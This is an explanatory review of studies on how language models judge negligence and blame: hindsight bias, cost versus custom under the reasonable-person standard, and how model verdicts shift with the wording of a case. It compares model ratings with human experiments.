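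An observer can also go straight from step 1 to step 5. They may agree that John and Paul took the same risk but still want to punish John more heavily because he badly hurt somebody. Experimenters can isolate this reaction by telling participants the probability of each result, so that nobody has a reason to revise it afterwards. If participants still rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, psychologists call that outcome bias. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* distinguishes it from hindsight bias because it does not depend on revising the probability.

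Criminal law can take the harm itself into account, so prosecutors can charge John with a more serious offence than Paul. But negligence depends on whether John should have noticed the risk before he hit anybody. Paul took the same risk in the same condition, so a jury that finds one of them negligent should find the other negligent too.

Drunk driving is careless whether or not it causes harm, so hindsight hardly affects whether John is judged negligent. It matters more when the seriousness of the risk was debatable. Suppose a manager delays a repair because an engineer told her the part would probably last another month, and the part fails the next day. If the failure now looks inevitable, she may lose her job over a decision that was reasonable when she made it.

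As with the gas explosion, however, raising an estimate after an accident is not always a mistake. Suppose an observer does not know how busy John's roads were. The drive had a 1% chance of injuring someone if they were quiet and a 10% chance if they were busy, and the observer thinks the two equally likely, so the overall estimate is 5.5%. An injury is ten times as likely on busy roads. Once the observer hears of one, it is therefore ten times as likely that the roads were busy as that they were quiet, and the estimate becomes

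$$\frac{10}{11}\times 10\% + \frac{1}{11}\times 1\% \approx 9.2\%$$

This reasoning about the roads is sound, but John did not know how busy they would be either. Whether he was negligent depends on the risk he should have recognised when he started the car, which was still 5.5%. Researchers studying hindsight therefore need to ask separately how likely the harm was and what the person had reason to believe.

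### Judging a case with one ending

In one experiment from *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023), people read a vignette without its ending and estimated how likely a bad outcome was and how much reason the protagonist had to expect it. Half then learned that the bad outcome had happened, and the rest learned that it had not. Everyone answered the two questions again and rated the protagonist's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment. The early estimates were meant to act as anchors, since someone who has just put the risk at 20% should find it harder to claim afterwards that it was obviously high.

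The anchors did not prevent the bias. The two groups gave similar estimates before they knew the ending, but afterwards the group that read the bad ending gave higher ratings on both probability questions and for negligence, blame and punishment. The effect sizes ranged from just over 0.46 to 0.83. Almeida and colleagues' summary of the experiment lists a difference for each of the six ratings except recklessness.

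They then ran the same procedure 100 times on each of the four 2023 chatbots they had tested on the chairman case. Each model first estimated the probabilities. The researchers then gave it the ending and its own estimates, and asked for the six ratings as numbers only.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave higher ratings after the bad ending on all six questions. Gemini Pro did so only on the two probability questions, with effect sizes of 3.00 and 2.70. The significant effects across the models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, compared with a largest effect of 0.83 in humans.

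Part of that difference arises because the models' answers varied less than people's, with an average spread of 0.88 compared with 1.62. Multiplying each effect size by the corresponding average spread gives a rough estimate of the raw gap between the two endings.

| Effect | *d* | Average spread | Approximate raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, largest | 0.83 | 1.62 | 1.3 points |
| Models, smallest | 1.43 | 0.88 | 1.3 points |
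| Models, largest | 5.97 | 0.88 | 5.3 points |

The smallest effect in the models may therefore reflect a shift in judgment no bigger than the largest one in people. The largest effect in the models, 5.97, is harder to discount, because it would mean a shift of 5.3 points, most of a seven-point scale. These conversions are approximate, since the averages pool six questions that did not all use the same scale, and a model whose answers to one question varied unusually little could reach 5.97 with a smaller shift.

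A better check is to compare the raw gaps, without dividing by the spread. Almeida and colleagues did this with a regression for each of the six questions and found that the gaps differed between respondents on every question. The regressions don't show which respondents differed from each other, and Gemini Pro's small gaps on four of the questions may account for some of the result. Still, together with the size of the effects, the result makes it unlikely that uniform answers explain everything.

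The ending outweighed the models' usual tendency to stay consistent with their earlier answers, which were in their context. The models are also unlikely to have memorised the human results, since Kneer and Skoczeń's paper was very new when the tests were run.

The ratings of recklessness are the most worrying for legal use. An injury may be evidence of how large the risk was, but it is very weak evidence that the protagonist was aware of the risk, and awareness separates recklessness from negligence in the *Model Penal Code*. If a model's judgments shifted in the same way when it applied the code's definitions, it could classify a negligent homicide as manslaughter because of the outcome.

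The results for Llama 2 and Gemini Pro need particular caution. The researchers could use 99 of GPT-4's 100 runs and 77 of Claude 2.1's, but only 54 of Llama 2's and 28 of Gemini Pro's, because the rest contained the wrong number of answers or none. They suspect that Gemini Pro was not responding properly to the task. Llama 2's two groups already gave different estimates before the ending appeared (*d* = 0.60), when their prompts were still identical. This may be chance. But if one ending made Llama 2 more likely to produce an unusable answer, discarding those runs would make the two groups less comparable and account for some of the difference in their later estimates.

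### Judging both endings together

In another of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, each participant saw both the good and the bad ending before rating either. All six ratings still differed between the endings, but the differences were small for everything except blame and punishment, and the largest of these small differences was for negligence (*d* = 0.26). So when people could see that the two cases differed only in luck, they mostly agreed that the risk and the carelessness were the same but still blamed the unlucky person more, which is close to the distinction the law makes.

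GPT-4 showed the same pattern more strongly. Its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between the endings, but its ratings of blame and punishment remained much higher after the bad ending. Gemini Pro's ratings did not differ significantly on any question, but with only 27 usable runs, this is weak evidence that it was unbiased.

Seeing both endings helped Claude 2.1 much less. Its ratings of the objective probability of harm no longer differed significantly (*d* = 0.22), but the other five ratings still did, as the table shows.

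| Claude 2.1's rating | *d* with one ending | *d* with both endings |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Claude 2.1 thus agreed that the harm had been equally likely in both versions, yet still found the protagonist more negligent when it happened. This is hard to defend because the two ratings, given together, contradict each other. For Llama 2, every effect except the one on the reason to expect harm was larger with both endings than with one, ranging from 3.32 to 6.01. Seeing the endings side by side may have drawn its attention to the outcome, which should not have affected its ratings.

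The format may also partly explain GPT-4's success. It put the objective probability at 50% for both endings in all 99 usable runs. This could reflect a judgment that the endings do not change the risk, but 50% is also a natural answer for a model that cannot estimate the risk. The models also gave all twelve ratings in a single response, so GPT-4 could have kept its answers consistent by repeating the numbers it had just written.

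The experiment with both endings also differed from the other in leaving out the early estimates. This is unlikely to explain the improvement, since early estimates should reduce hindsight bias if they have any effect. A more practical limit is that a real case has only one ending, so anyone using this method would have to write the other and ask the model about both. That is a different remedy from hiding the outcome.

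These experiments also show why agreement with people is a poor standard for judging a model. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 when it saw one ending, even though its outcome effects were much larger than theirs. A correlation can be high whenever two sets of ratings rise and fall together, even if the changes differ in size. Almeida and colleagues add that people are biased too. If developers kept reducing a model's hindsight bias, it would become more like people until it was as biased as they are, and then less like them. An employer deciding whether someone was careless should prefer the less biased model, even if it agrees less with people.

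### Tests on newer models

All four chatbots predate the current generation, and each had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Later tests cover newer models but focus on probability estimates, which are an early step in how knowing about harm leads to blame.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for hindsight bias and 29 other biases. Each test gives the model two nearly identical versions of a decision that a manager might face, one of which contains the detail that could trigger the bias. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, filled in the particulars, which produced 1,000 tests for each bias. In the most common form of the score, the researchers divide the difference between the two answers by the larger answer:

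$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the answers to the two versions, and $k$ is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. The models averaged 0.33 for hindsight bias, compared with 0.01 for random answers. GPT-4o scored 0.34. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17, and Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.53, about three times as high.

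The smallest Llama model had the lowest score, 0.12, but it failed to choose an option in a third of all the tests, so its low score is not evidence of good judgment. The scores also measure relative change, so an answer that moves from 2 to 3 and one that moves from 60 to 90 would both score 0.33. The scores show that hindsight bias was common among the models of 2024, but not how many percentage points it added to an estimate or whether people would have done better.

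Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measures the change in percentage points and includes several recent models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The materials are 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate conversations, a model estimates the probability of an outcome under four conditions:

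- *foresight*: it knows only the situation;
- *hindsight with an instruction*: it learns that the outcome happened, and has to set this aside and predict from the situation alone;
- *hindsight without an instruction*: it gets the same retrospective question, but nothing tells it to ignore the outcome;
- *confirmation*: it learns that the outcome happened and then gets the foresight question again, so the right answer is 100%.

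The main measure is the average change from foresight to hindsight across the two outcomes of a situation:

$$b = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left[H(O_k) - F(O_k)\right]$$

$F(O_k)$ is the model's foresight estimate for outcome $k$, and $H(O_k)$ is its estimate after learning that this outcome happened. If the model's estimate rises from 40% in foresight to 70% in hindsight for both outcomes, $b$ is 30 points. The table shows the change with and without the instruction, and how far the model's average answer fell below 100% in the confirmation condition.

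| Model | Change with instruction | Change without instruction | Shortfall in confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 24.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 6.0 |

With the instruction, no model showed the usual hindsight bias. Most rated the outcome as slightly *less* likely than when they had not been told it happened, as if they were overcorrecting. Jhang does not settle on a cause but notes that the situations are public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

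Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates rose by 46 points. If it was estimating how likely the outcome looked beforehand, as intended, this is an extreme hindsight bias. But it may have been estimating how likely the outcome was given everything in the prompt, in which case an answer near 100% is correct. The confirmation results give some support to this second reading. GPT-6.1 Sol always answered 100% when the prompt stated that the outcome had happened. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort Gemini answered only about 75%, as if they were still predicting the outcome, and they are also the two whose estimates hardly changed without the instruction. They may therefore appear to resist hindsight partly because they tend to answer the foresight question whatever the prompt asks for. Six configurations are too few to be sure.

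The wording of the request can make a large difference. An investigator who tells GPT-6.1 Sol the outcome and asks how likely it was could get a figure close to certainty and easily mistake it for a finding that the accident was foreseeable. In this experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt removed the whole effect.

Jhang also tested whether asking for several estimates at once helps. The model gives five probabilities, each weighted by how plausible it considers that figure, and a program takes the weighted average. The idea resembles a finding that averaging several guesses from the same person can improve accuracy. When models were told to ignore the outcome, the method mainly reduced overcorrection. The high-effort Gemini's shift went from −4.0 points to +0.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from −3.2 to −1.4, while GPT-6.1 Sol's barely changed. GPT-OSS-120b, which had shown no shift when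 it gave a single answer, now showed a hindsight bias of about six points.

These results are encouraging about how knowing the outcome affects a model's probability estimates, but Jhang did not ask the models about negligence or blame, and the situations involve no allegation of carelessness. Claude 2.1 rated the harm as equally likely under both endings and still found more negligence after the bad one. Repeating Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on current models, with and without the instruction, would show whether they still do this.

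The instruction may also work less well on longer and messier material. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowledge of later events shifted models' comparisons of clinical timelines, and another by Li and colleagues that found limits to how well models can simulate not knowing what happened next. Short descriptions of everyday situations contain little besides the facts, whereas people usually write an accident file after the accident and because of it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages that could bias readers of the news, lists typical signs of hindsight, including phrases such as "anyone could have seen this coming" and a selective use of early warnings that leaves out how uncertain things were at the time. In the case of the manager who delayed a repair, the file might include every email about the worn part but omit the dozens of similar parts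 that held. Even if a model ignored the failure as instructed, it would still be reading a file that someone had assembled to explain that failure.

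## How do models judge what a reasonable person would have done?

To decide whether the manager who delayed a repair was negligent, someone who ignores the outcome must still judge whether a reasonable person in her position would have replaced the part sooner. To be criminally negligent under the *Model Penal Code*, she must have fallen far below that standard. Most disputes about reasonable care arise in tort, the civil law under which injured people claim compensation, and there an ordinary lapse is enough. American judges usually leave the decision to a jury. Gilles (2001) notes in *On Determining Negligence* that standard jury instructions typically tell jurors to apply the reasonable person standard without defining it, while appeal courts tend to describe negligence in terms of costs and benefits.

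### Cost and custom

The best-known economic test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), describes how Judge Learned Hand decided whether the owner should have kept someone on it. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

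$$B < P \times L$$

$B$ is the burden, or cost, of the precaution. $P$ is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm, and $L$ is the size of the harm. Suppose that replacing the part immediately costs $2,000 and that a failure would do $100,000 of damage. If waiting adds a 1% chance of failure, immediate replacement prevents an expected $1,000 of damage, so the manager may wait. If waiting adds a 5% chance, it prevents an expected $5,000 and she should replace the part. The answer depends on $P$, which tends to seem larger in hindsight.

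On the rival account, a reasonable person follows custom, doing what others in the same position normally do. If nine managers in ten would have replaced the part, this one was careless to wait, regardless of how the costs and risks compare. Jurors can apply this test without figures for $B$, $P$ and $L$, which lawyers can rarely supply. But a whole trade can be careless. Hand wrote in 1932 that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". American courts therefore treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as its definition.

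Kantian critics object that the Hand formula lets people endanger others whenever safety is expensive. Jaeger points out that the formula implies I should not spend $500 to spare you an expected loss of $499. Kantians ask instead whether I exposed you to a significant risk that you had not accepted, and the strictest ignore what the precaution would have cost me.

### What ordinary people consider

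Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested whether lay people rely on cost or custom to judge what is reasonable. In one of the cases, a man is burned in an accident that would not have hurt him if a transport company had bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides. These trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than ordinary ones. Participants also read that either 10% or 90% of companies in the same position would have bought them.

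Each of the 99 participants judged four such cases, one for each combination of cost and custom. They gave a verdict on each and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the verdict and rating into a score from 0 (complete confidence that the defendant was not negligent) to 21 (complete confidence that the defendant was negligent).

Custom made a large difference. When 90% would have taken the precaution, 77% of verdicts were for negligence, compared with 49% when only 10% would have. Cost had no statistically significant effect, moving the average score by only 1.1 points. Even when the precaution was both unusual and not worth its cost, 42% of participants found the defendant negligent. This means that many of them were also considering something else.

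The difference in custom (10% versus 90%) was ninefold and the difference in cost ($25,000 versus $75,000) only threefold, so custom might have been more striking. Jaeger therefore ran another experiment with 111 people in which the precaution cost either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times as much. Cost still had no effect. A further experiment varied custom in five steps from 0% to 90%. Negligence scores rose fairly steadily, with no clear jump at 50%, so participants did not seem to be considering only what the majority does.

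However, people do give cost some weight. Jaeger (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,046 people judged cases that stated the cost of the precaution and the probability and size of the harm. Participants found defendants more negligent when the precaution was worth its cost. They also gave the probability of harm more weight than the Hand formula does, which fits the Kantian account better. Jaeger suggests that information about custom may have overpowered the effect of cost in the earlier experiments.

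### Do models weigh cost and custom as people do?

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated Jaeger's first experiment on seven models, including GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Medium. Each model played 99 invented people, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high school education who leaned Democrat. Each persona judged four cases, each in a new conversation. Arbel then repeated everything without personas. The two runs produced 5,529 usable answers in total.

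The table shows how many points each factor added to the negligence score.

| Respondents | Precaution is common | Precaution is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Seven models, with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Seven models, without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |
| Mistral Medium, with personas | 7.42 | 1.69 |

When assigned personas, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to custom than to cost, as people did. Arbel argues that a model reciting legal textbooks would have given more weight to cost, so the models must have learned how ordinary people talk about carelessness.

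The sizes of the effects were much less similar to those in people. With personas, custom affected the models' judgments about twice as much as it affected people's, and the effect of cost was about four times as large as in people. Without personas, which is how an insurance clerk would probably use a chatbot, cost affected the models' judgments six times as much as people's, and almost as much as custom did.

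Some of this could come from the scoring, because a model that is always very confident moves further along the scale when it changes its verdict. But if models had given the same verdicts as people, always with complete confidence, custom would have added 28% of 21 points, or about 5.9. It added 9.71, so the models probably also changed their verdicts more often than people did.

Arbel suggests two possible reasons for the models' sensitivity to cost. The models may have learned from legal writing that cost should matter, or people may care about cost too and Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. Jaeger's later work supports the idea that people care about cost, but only in cases that don't mention custom. When participants had information about both custom and cost, and the cost difference was much larger, their average score was 13.5 when the precaution was worth its cost and 13.7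 when it was not. In such cases, the models seem to differ from people.

The models' preference for custom is also less certain than it looks. Arbel used only the threefold difference in cost, so custom may have come out ahead because the contrast in custom was stronger. Jaeger ruled this out for people, but the same may not be true of models, especially since cost mattered nearly as much as custom when they had no personas. Jaeger had also published the full text of the cases in 2021, so the models may have seen them, and the results, in training. Using separate conversations doesn't prevent that, and Arbel accepts that some leakage is possible.

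In Arbel's two other replications, the models also usually reproduced the direction of people's judgments but not their size. One used a story by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers in which a clerk lies to a customer who is buying something only to earn reward points. People think a lie about the points matters more to him than a lie about what the product is, yet they see *more* consent when the lie is about the points. Seven of eight models reproduced each half of this pattern. But on a seven-point scale, people rated the customer's consent at 4.72 when the lie was about the points, and the models rated it at 2.42. Anyone who took the models' figure as public opinion would wrongly conclude that most people saw little consent.

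The other replication concerned a fee hidden in the small print of a contract. Like people, all eight models gave their highest ratings to whether a court would enforce the fee, lower ratings to whether the customer had really consented to it, and the lowest to whether it was fair. Five of the eight gave ratings closer to those of lay people than to those of legally trained respondents, but this could easily be chance. Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters.

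In these negligence cases, the prompt stated what others would have done. A real case file may not, and a model would then have to rely on its own idea of normal behaviour, which may be better than how people actually behave. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model gave the average amount of something, such as daily hours of television, the ideal amount, and a sample value. In 24 of 36 categories, the sample was on the ideal side of the average. Chance would produce about 18, so the tendency is modest, but it could lead a model to hold a defendant to a higher standard of care than people actually meet.

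### Asking models for a reasonable number

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) examined the standards that models apply when a prompt contains almost no facts. They asked 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Thirteen came from Tobia (2018), who found that people's idea of a reasonable amount depends partly on what is average and partly on what is good. About half of the 500 participants gave reasonable amounts and the rest gave ideal ones.

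The 26 models came from six companies and dated from 2024 and 2025. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told each model to imagine that it was making the judgment for a legal purpose and to reply with a number only, without any reasoning. They asked every question 20 times per model, and compared the answers with people's in three ways:

- *Spread* (the Brown–Forsythe test): do the answers in one group lie further from that group's middle answer than those in the other?
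- *Overall distribution* (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test): take any number and compare the share of people and the share of model answers at or below it. How large does the difference between the two shares get?
- *Direction* (the Brunner–Munzel test): if you pick one model answer and one human answer at random, how often is the model's higher? Ties count as half, so 50% means that neither group tends to give higher numbers.

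The groups differed significantly in spread on 20 questions, in overall distribution on 23 and in direction on 19. Only the questions about building delays and a colleague's inappropriate comments showed no significant difference on any test. But these tests treat roughly 500 model answers as if each came from a separate respondent, when only 26 models produced them. This exaggerates the statistical significance, so the sizes of the differences are more informative.

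Most were moderate, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments. The table shows some of the exceptions.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median | How often the model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant to remove them | 10 | 90 | 94% |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 79% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 | 78% |
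| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 | 66% |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 17% |

### Do models favour governments and companies?

Patel and colleagues see a tendency in these answers to favour the government and corporations. Models also allowed police to track a suspect by GPS without a warrant for longer than people did, with a median of 2 instead of 1. (The paper gives these figures in days, although the question asked for weeks.)

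Other answers point the opposite way. Models set a lower price than people did, usually $50, for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, which favours protesters over the city. They also allowed a builder less in unexpected extra costs on a $10,000 contract and tolerated fewer data breaches at a technology company. But they accepted higher interest rates on loans and less notice from landlords, which could be further evidence of a tilt towards business. The researchers did not design the questions to detect political or commercial bias, and with 25 varied questions it is easy to find several that fit a pattern after seeing the answers. The evidence that models favour the government in criminal procedure and immigration is more consistent, but it comes from only four questions.

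Even the gap on detention may have arisen because models and people interpreted the question differently. It asked how long the government "can" detain someone. Models may have been recalling a legal limit, since the US Immigration and Nationality Act sets 90 days as the normal period for removing someone after a final removal order, while people said what seemed fair to them. The gap would still matter to a court that wanted a lay opinion, but it would not show that the models sympathise with the government.

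Numbers like these are also hard to turn into a finding of negligence. Patel and colleagues give the example of a grocery store that has to clean up a spill within a reasonable time. A jury would hear how busy the aisle was, how many staff were on duty and whether anybody had reported the spill. A single figure for spills in general leaves all of this out. The question about carmakers is even further from a real case, because a company that spends 15% of its profits on safety can still leave out a cheap part that would have saved a life. A model that gives 5% as a reasonable share might still find that company negligent. To find out whether the apparent tilt affects verdicts, researchers would have to give models full cases against companies and public bodies and compare the models' decisions with people's.

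### Why uniform answers matter

Model answers usually varied less than people's. Patel and colleagues measure this by the typical distance from the middle answer (the median absolute deviation). Of the 22 questions for which they list it, it was smaller for the models on 13, larger on five and the same on four. For the price of a demonstration permit, it was $75 among people and zero among models. But for detention it was 8 days among people and 60 among models, so the models were far from agreeing on 90 days.

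Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not reveal how much disagreement it can describe. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions can describe a spread of opinion but fail to reproduce it when they give each answer in a separate call, and it attributes the narrow range of answers to that training. Asking a different company's model may not help much either, since almost every model in Patel and colleagues' study gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord.

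Patel and colleagues argue that models sometimes turn a standard into a rule in this way. A rule fixes the answer in advance, like a speed limit, while a standard such as reasonable care leaves room for judgment. One advantage of a rule is that landlords and tenants with the same dispute would get the same answer. But a legislature can debate and vote on a rule before adopting it, and nobody did that for the models' 24-hour rule.

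The evidence for this claim is incomplete, though, because Patel and colleagues asked every respondent the same bare question. Their test shows whether people disagree about the same facts, but not whether their answers change when the facts do. A standard requires such changes, since a burst pipe, for example, justifies less notice than a routine inspection. The models Arbel tested reacted strongly when the facts changed, so a model that always answers 24 hours to the bare question might still give a different answer for a burst pipe.

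The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, says that juries decide what is reasonable partly because several minds are better than one and partly to bring in the community's values. In Jaeger's experiment, 77% of verdicts were for negligence when the precaution was common. If jurors were drawn at random from a population that divided this way, only about 4% of twelve-person juries would start out unanimous. In the rest, at least one juror would have to defend the minority view or be persuaded out of it. Twelve answers from the same model might be unanimous from the start, and if that answer was wrong, the model could repeat the mistake in every similar case.

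A uniform answer may also represent some groups better than others. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and graduates than to those of other groups, but the effect sizes were small (0.10 to 0.25). The human groups themselves differed significantly on only three questions, so this study gives little reason to think that the models' answers fail to reflect a large demographic divide. Groups could differ more on more contested subjects, such as whether a police stop was reasonable.

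Models' uniform answers could be most misleading when a judge has to decide whether a case needs a jury. Under the *Restatement*, reasonable care is a question for the jury when reasonable minds can differ about it. Arbel proposes that judges use models to check their intuitions about such questions, and discusses *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, in which a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken a television advertisement as a genuine offer of a fighter jet. A judge who asked a model the same question a hundred times and got the same answer each time might conclude that there was nothing to dispute, when a survey would have found people divided. The judge would do better to ask the model to estimate how a hundred people would split, and to check its estimates against real surveys on similar questions before relying on them.

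## Do the wording of an account and the people in it change the blame?

When a model judges how much notice a landlord owes a tenant, a burst pipe should make shorter notice acceptable. The answer should not change because the tenant tells the same story in the third person or because the landlord is a woman. In law, a detail is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. The labelling instructions in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) apply much the same idea to blame. People following them consider whether someone acted intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily, whether they broke a reasonable expectation or obligation, and whether they had an excuse. A verdict can properly change because of a new fact about any of these, but not because the account is reworded.

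### Rewording everyday disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much phrasing matters, using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each judged every post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

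Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edited the posts in several ways:

- *Surface edits* removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather.
- *Changes in point of view* either kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, or retold the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person".
- *Persuasive edits* added or changed a sentence to push the blame one way, for example by having the narrator mention that most people thought they had overreacted.

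Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all 100 kept the original conflict. The researchers then counted how often the verdict on an edited post differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original. Models' verdicts also vary when the post is unchanged, so the table begins with the share of posts on which those three runs disagreed.

| Model | Runs on original disagreed | Flips after surface edit | Flips after change in point of view | Flips after persuasive edit |
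|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Surface edits probably cause a few flips of their own, especially in GPT-4.1, although they are designed to be legally irrelevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after these edits are largely within the models' ordinary randomness, but randomness probably explains fewer of them than that. The first column counts a post if any of three runs differed, while the other columns compare a single run with the most common verdict. A single run has fewer chances to differ, so randomness alone should produce fewer flips than the first column suggests.

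Other small changes in grammar have similarly modest effects. In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), which tests how group identity affects models' explanations of success and failure, changing "X, a" to "X, who is" before the person's identity typically left 88% to 97% of the explanations unchanged.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person version 21.3%. The facts of the dispute stayed the same, so on a strict view no verdict should have changed, but the edits altered more than grammar. The first-person version replaced the forum's question with "Am I at fault?", and somebody who breaks a friend's vase by accident may be at fault without being an asshole. The third-person version reads like a neutral report, which a sensible reader trusts more than an account from someone with a stake in the result.

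Some sensitivity to who is telling the story is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't justify changing the verdict when the facts are not in dispute. Both changes moved verdicts away from blaming one side and towards blaming both or neither. The models also explained their verdicts more confidently, with fewer words such as "perhaps" and "seems". If one manager pastes in an employee's complaint and another summarises it in the third person, they could receive different verdicts on the same incident, and the second manager's would probably sound more certain.

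The persuasive edits differ in relevance. A narrator who admits to having reacted this way before adds a fact, though American courts restrict the use of past behaviour to show that someone acted in character. Saying that friends disapprove adds only opinions about facts the model already has, yet this edit raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest effect of any edit that increased blame on them. Narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong also attracted more blame, by 1.9 points, so the models were not simply telling narrators what they wanted to hear.

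### Why close cases flip

In one post, a man says his girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he tried to talk her out of it, and she felt judged. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced that question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

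Nothing he did to his girlfriend had changed, but the case was close to begin with, since he meant well and she was entitled to her tea. A model has to reduce many considerations to one label, and a slight change in phrasing can change that label only if the considerations on each side were almost balanced. In the same way, if the pass mark on an exam is 50, losing two marks fails a student with 51 but not one with 80.

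To measure how close a case was, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model for 15 verdicts on each of 200 unedited posts and calculated the normalised entropy of the answers:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

$K$ is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and $p_k$ is the share of answers that chose verdict $k$. The score is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A ten-to-five split between two verdicts gives about 0.40. Using fitted curves, the researchers estimated that an edit had a 15% to 25% chance of flipping the verdict at a score of 0.05, where a model nearly always gave the same answer, and a 35% to 55% chance at 0.40.

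The verdicts follow the same pattern. Edits flipped only 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party alone, but they flipped verdicts that blamed both sides or neither far more often. Most flips (58%) changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all.

A flip rate therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the model. Parties tend to settle or drop disputes with an obvious answer, so the ones that reach a tribunal or a formal grievance hearing may be more evenly balanced than the average Reddit post, and models may be less stable on them. A low flip rate can also understate the influence of phrasing, which may shift the model's judgment in the same direction in every case but change the label only in the few that were close to the dividing line.

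### Asking for the verdict first or last

The researchers also changed how they asked for a verdict on 100 unedited posts. Normally the models gave a verdict and then explained it. When they had to explain first, 22.8% of verdicts changed, even though the order of an answer has no legal relevance. The share that changed ranged from 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30% for Qwen2.5-72B. Explaining first also reduced the share of verdicts that blamed exactly one side, from 71.0% to 67.2%. A model that explains first can set out points on both sides before giving a verdict, rather than justifying one it has already given.

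Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions for a chatbot, changed 22.5% of verdicts. The effect was by far the largest for GPT-4.1, which changed 39% of its verdicts although it was otherwise the most consistent model.

The biggest change came from giving the model only the post, with no instructions or list of verdicts. The share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Models mostly offered support and practical advice instead. The overall flip rate of 55% is approximate, because another model had to translate this advice into verdicts, and two people who checked a sample of the translations agreed with each other only 66% of the time. Still, a model could give a very different impression of who was to blame when an employee describes a quarrel to a chatbot than when a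 personnel system requires a finding of fault.

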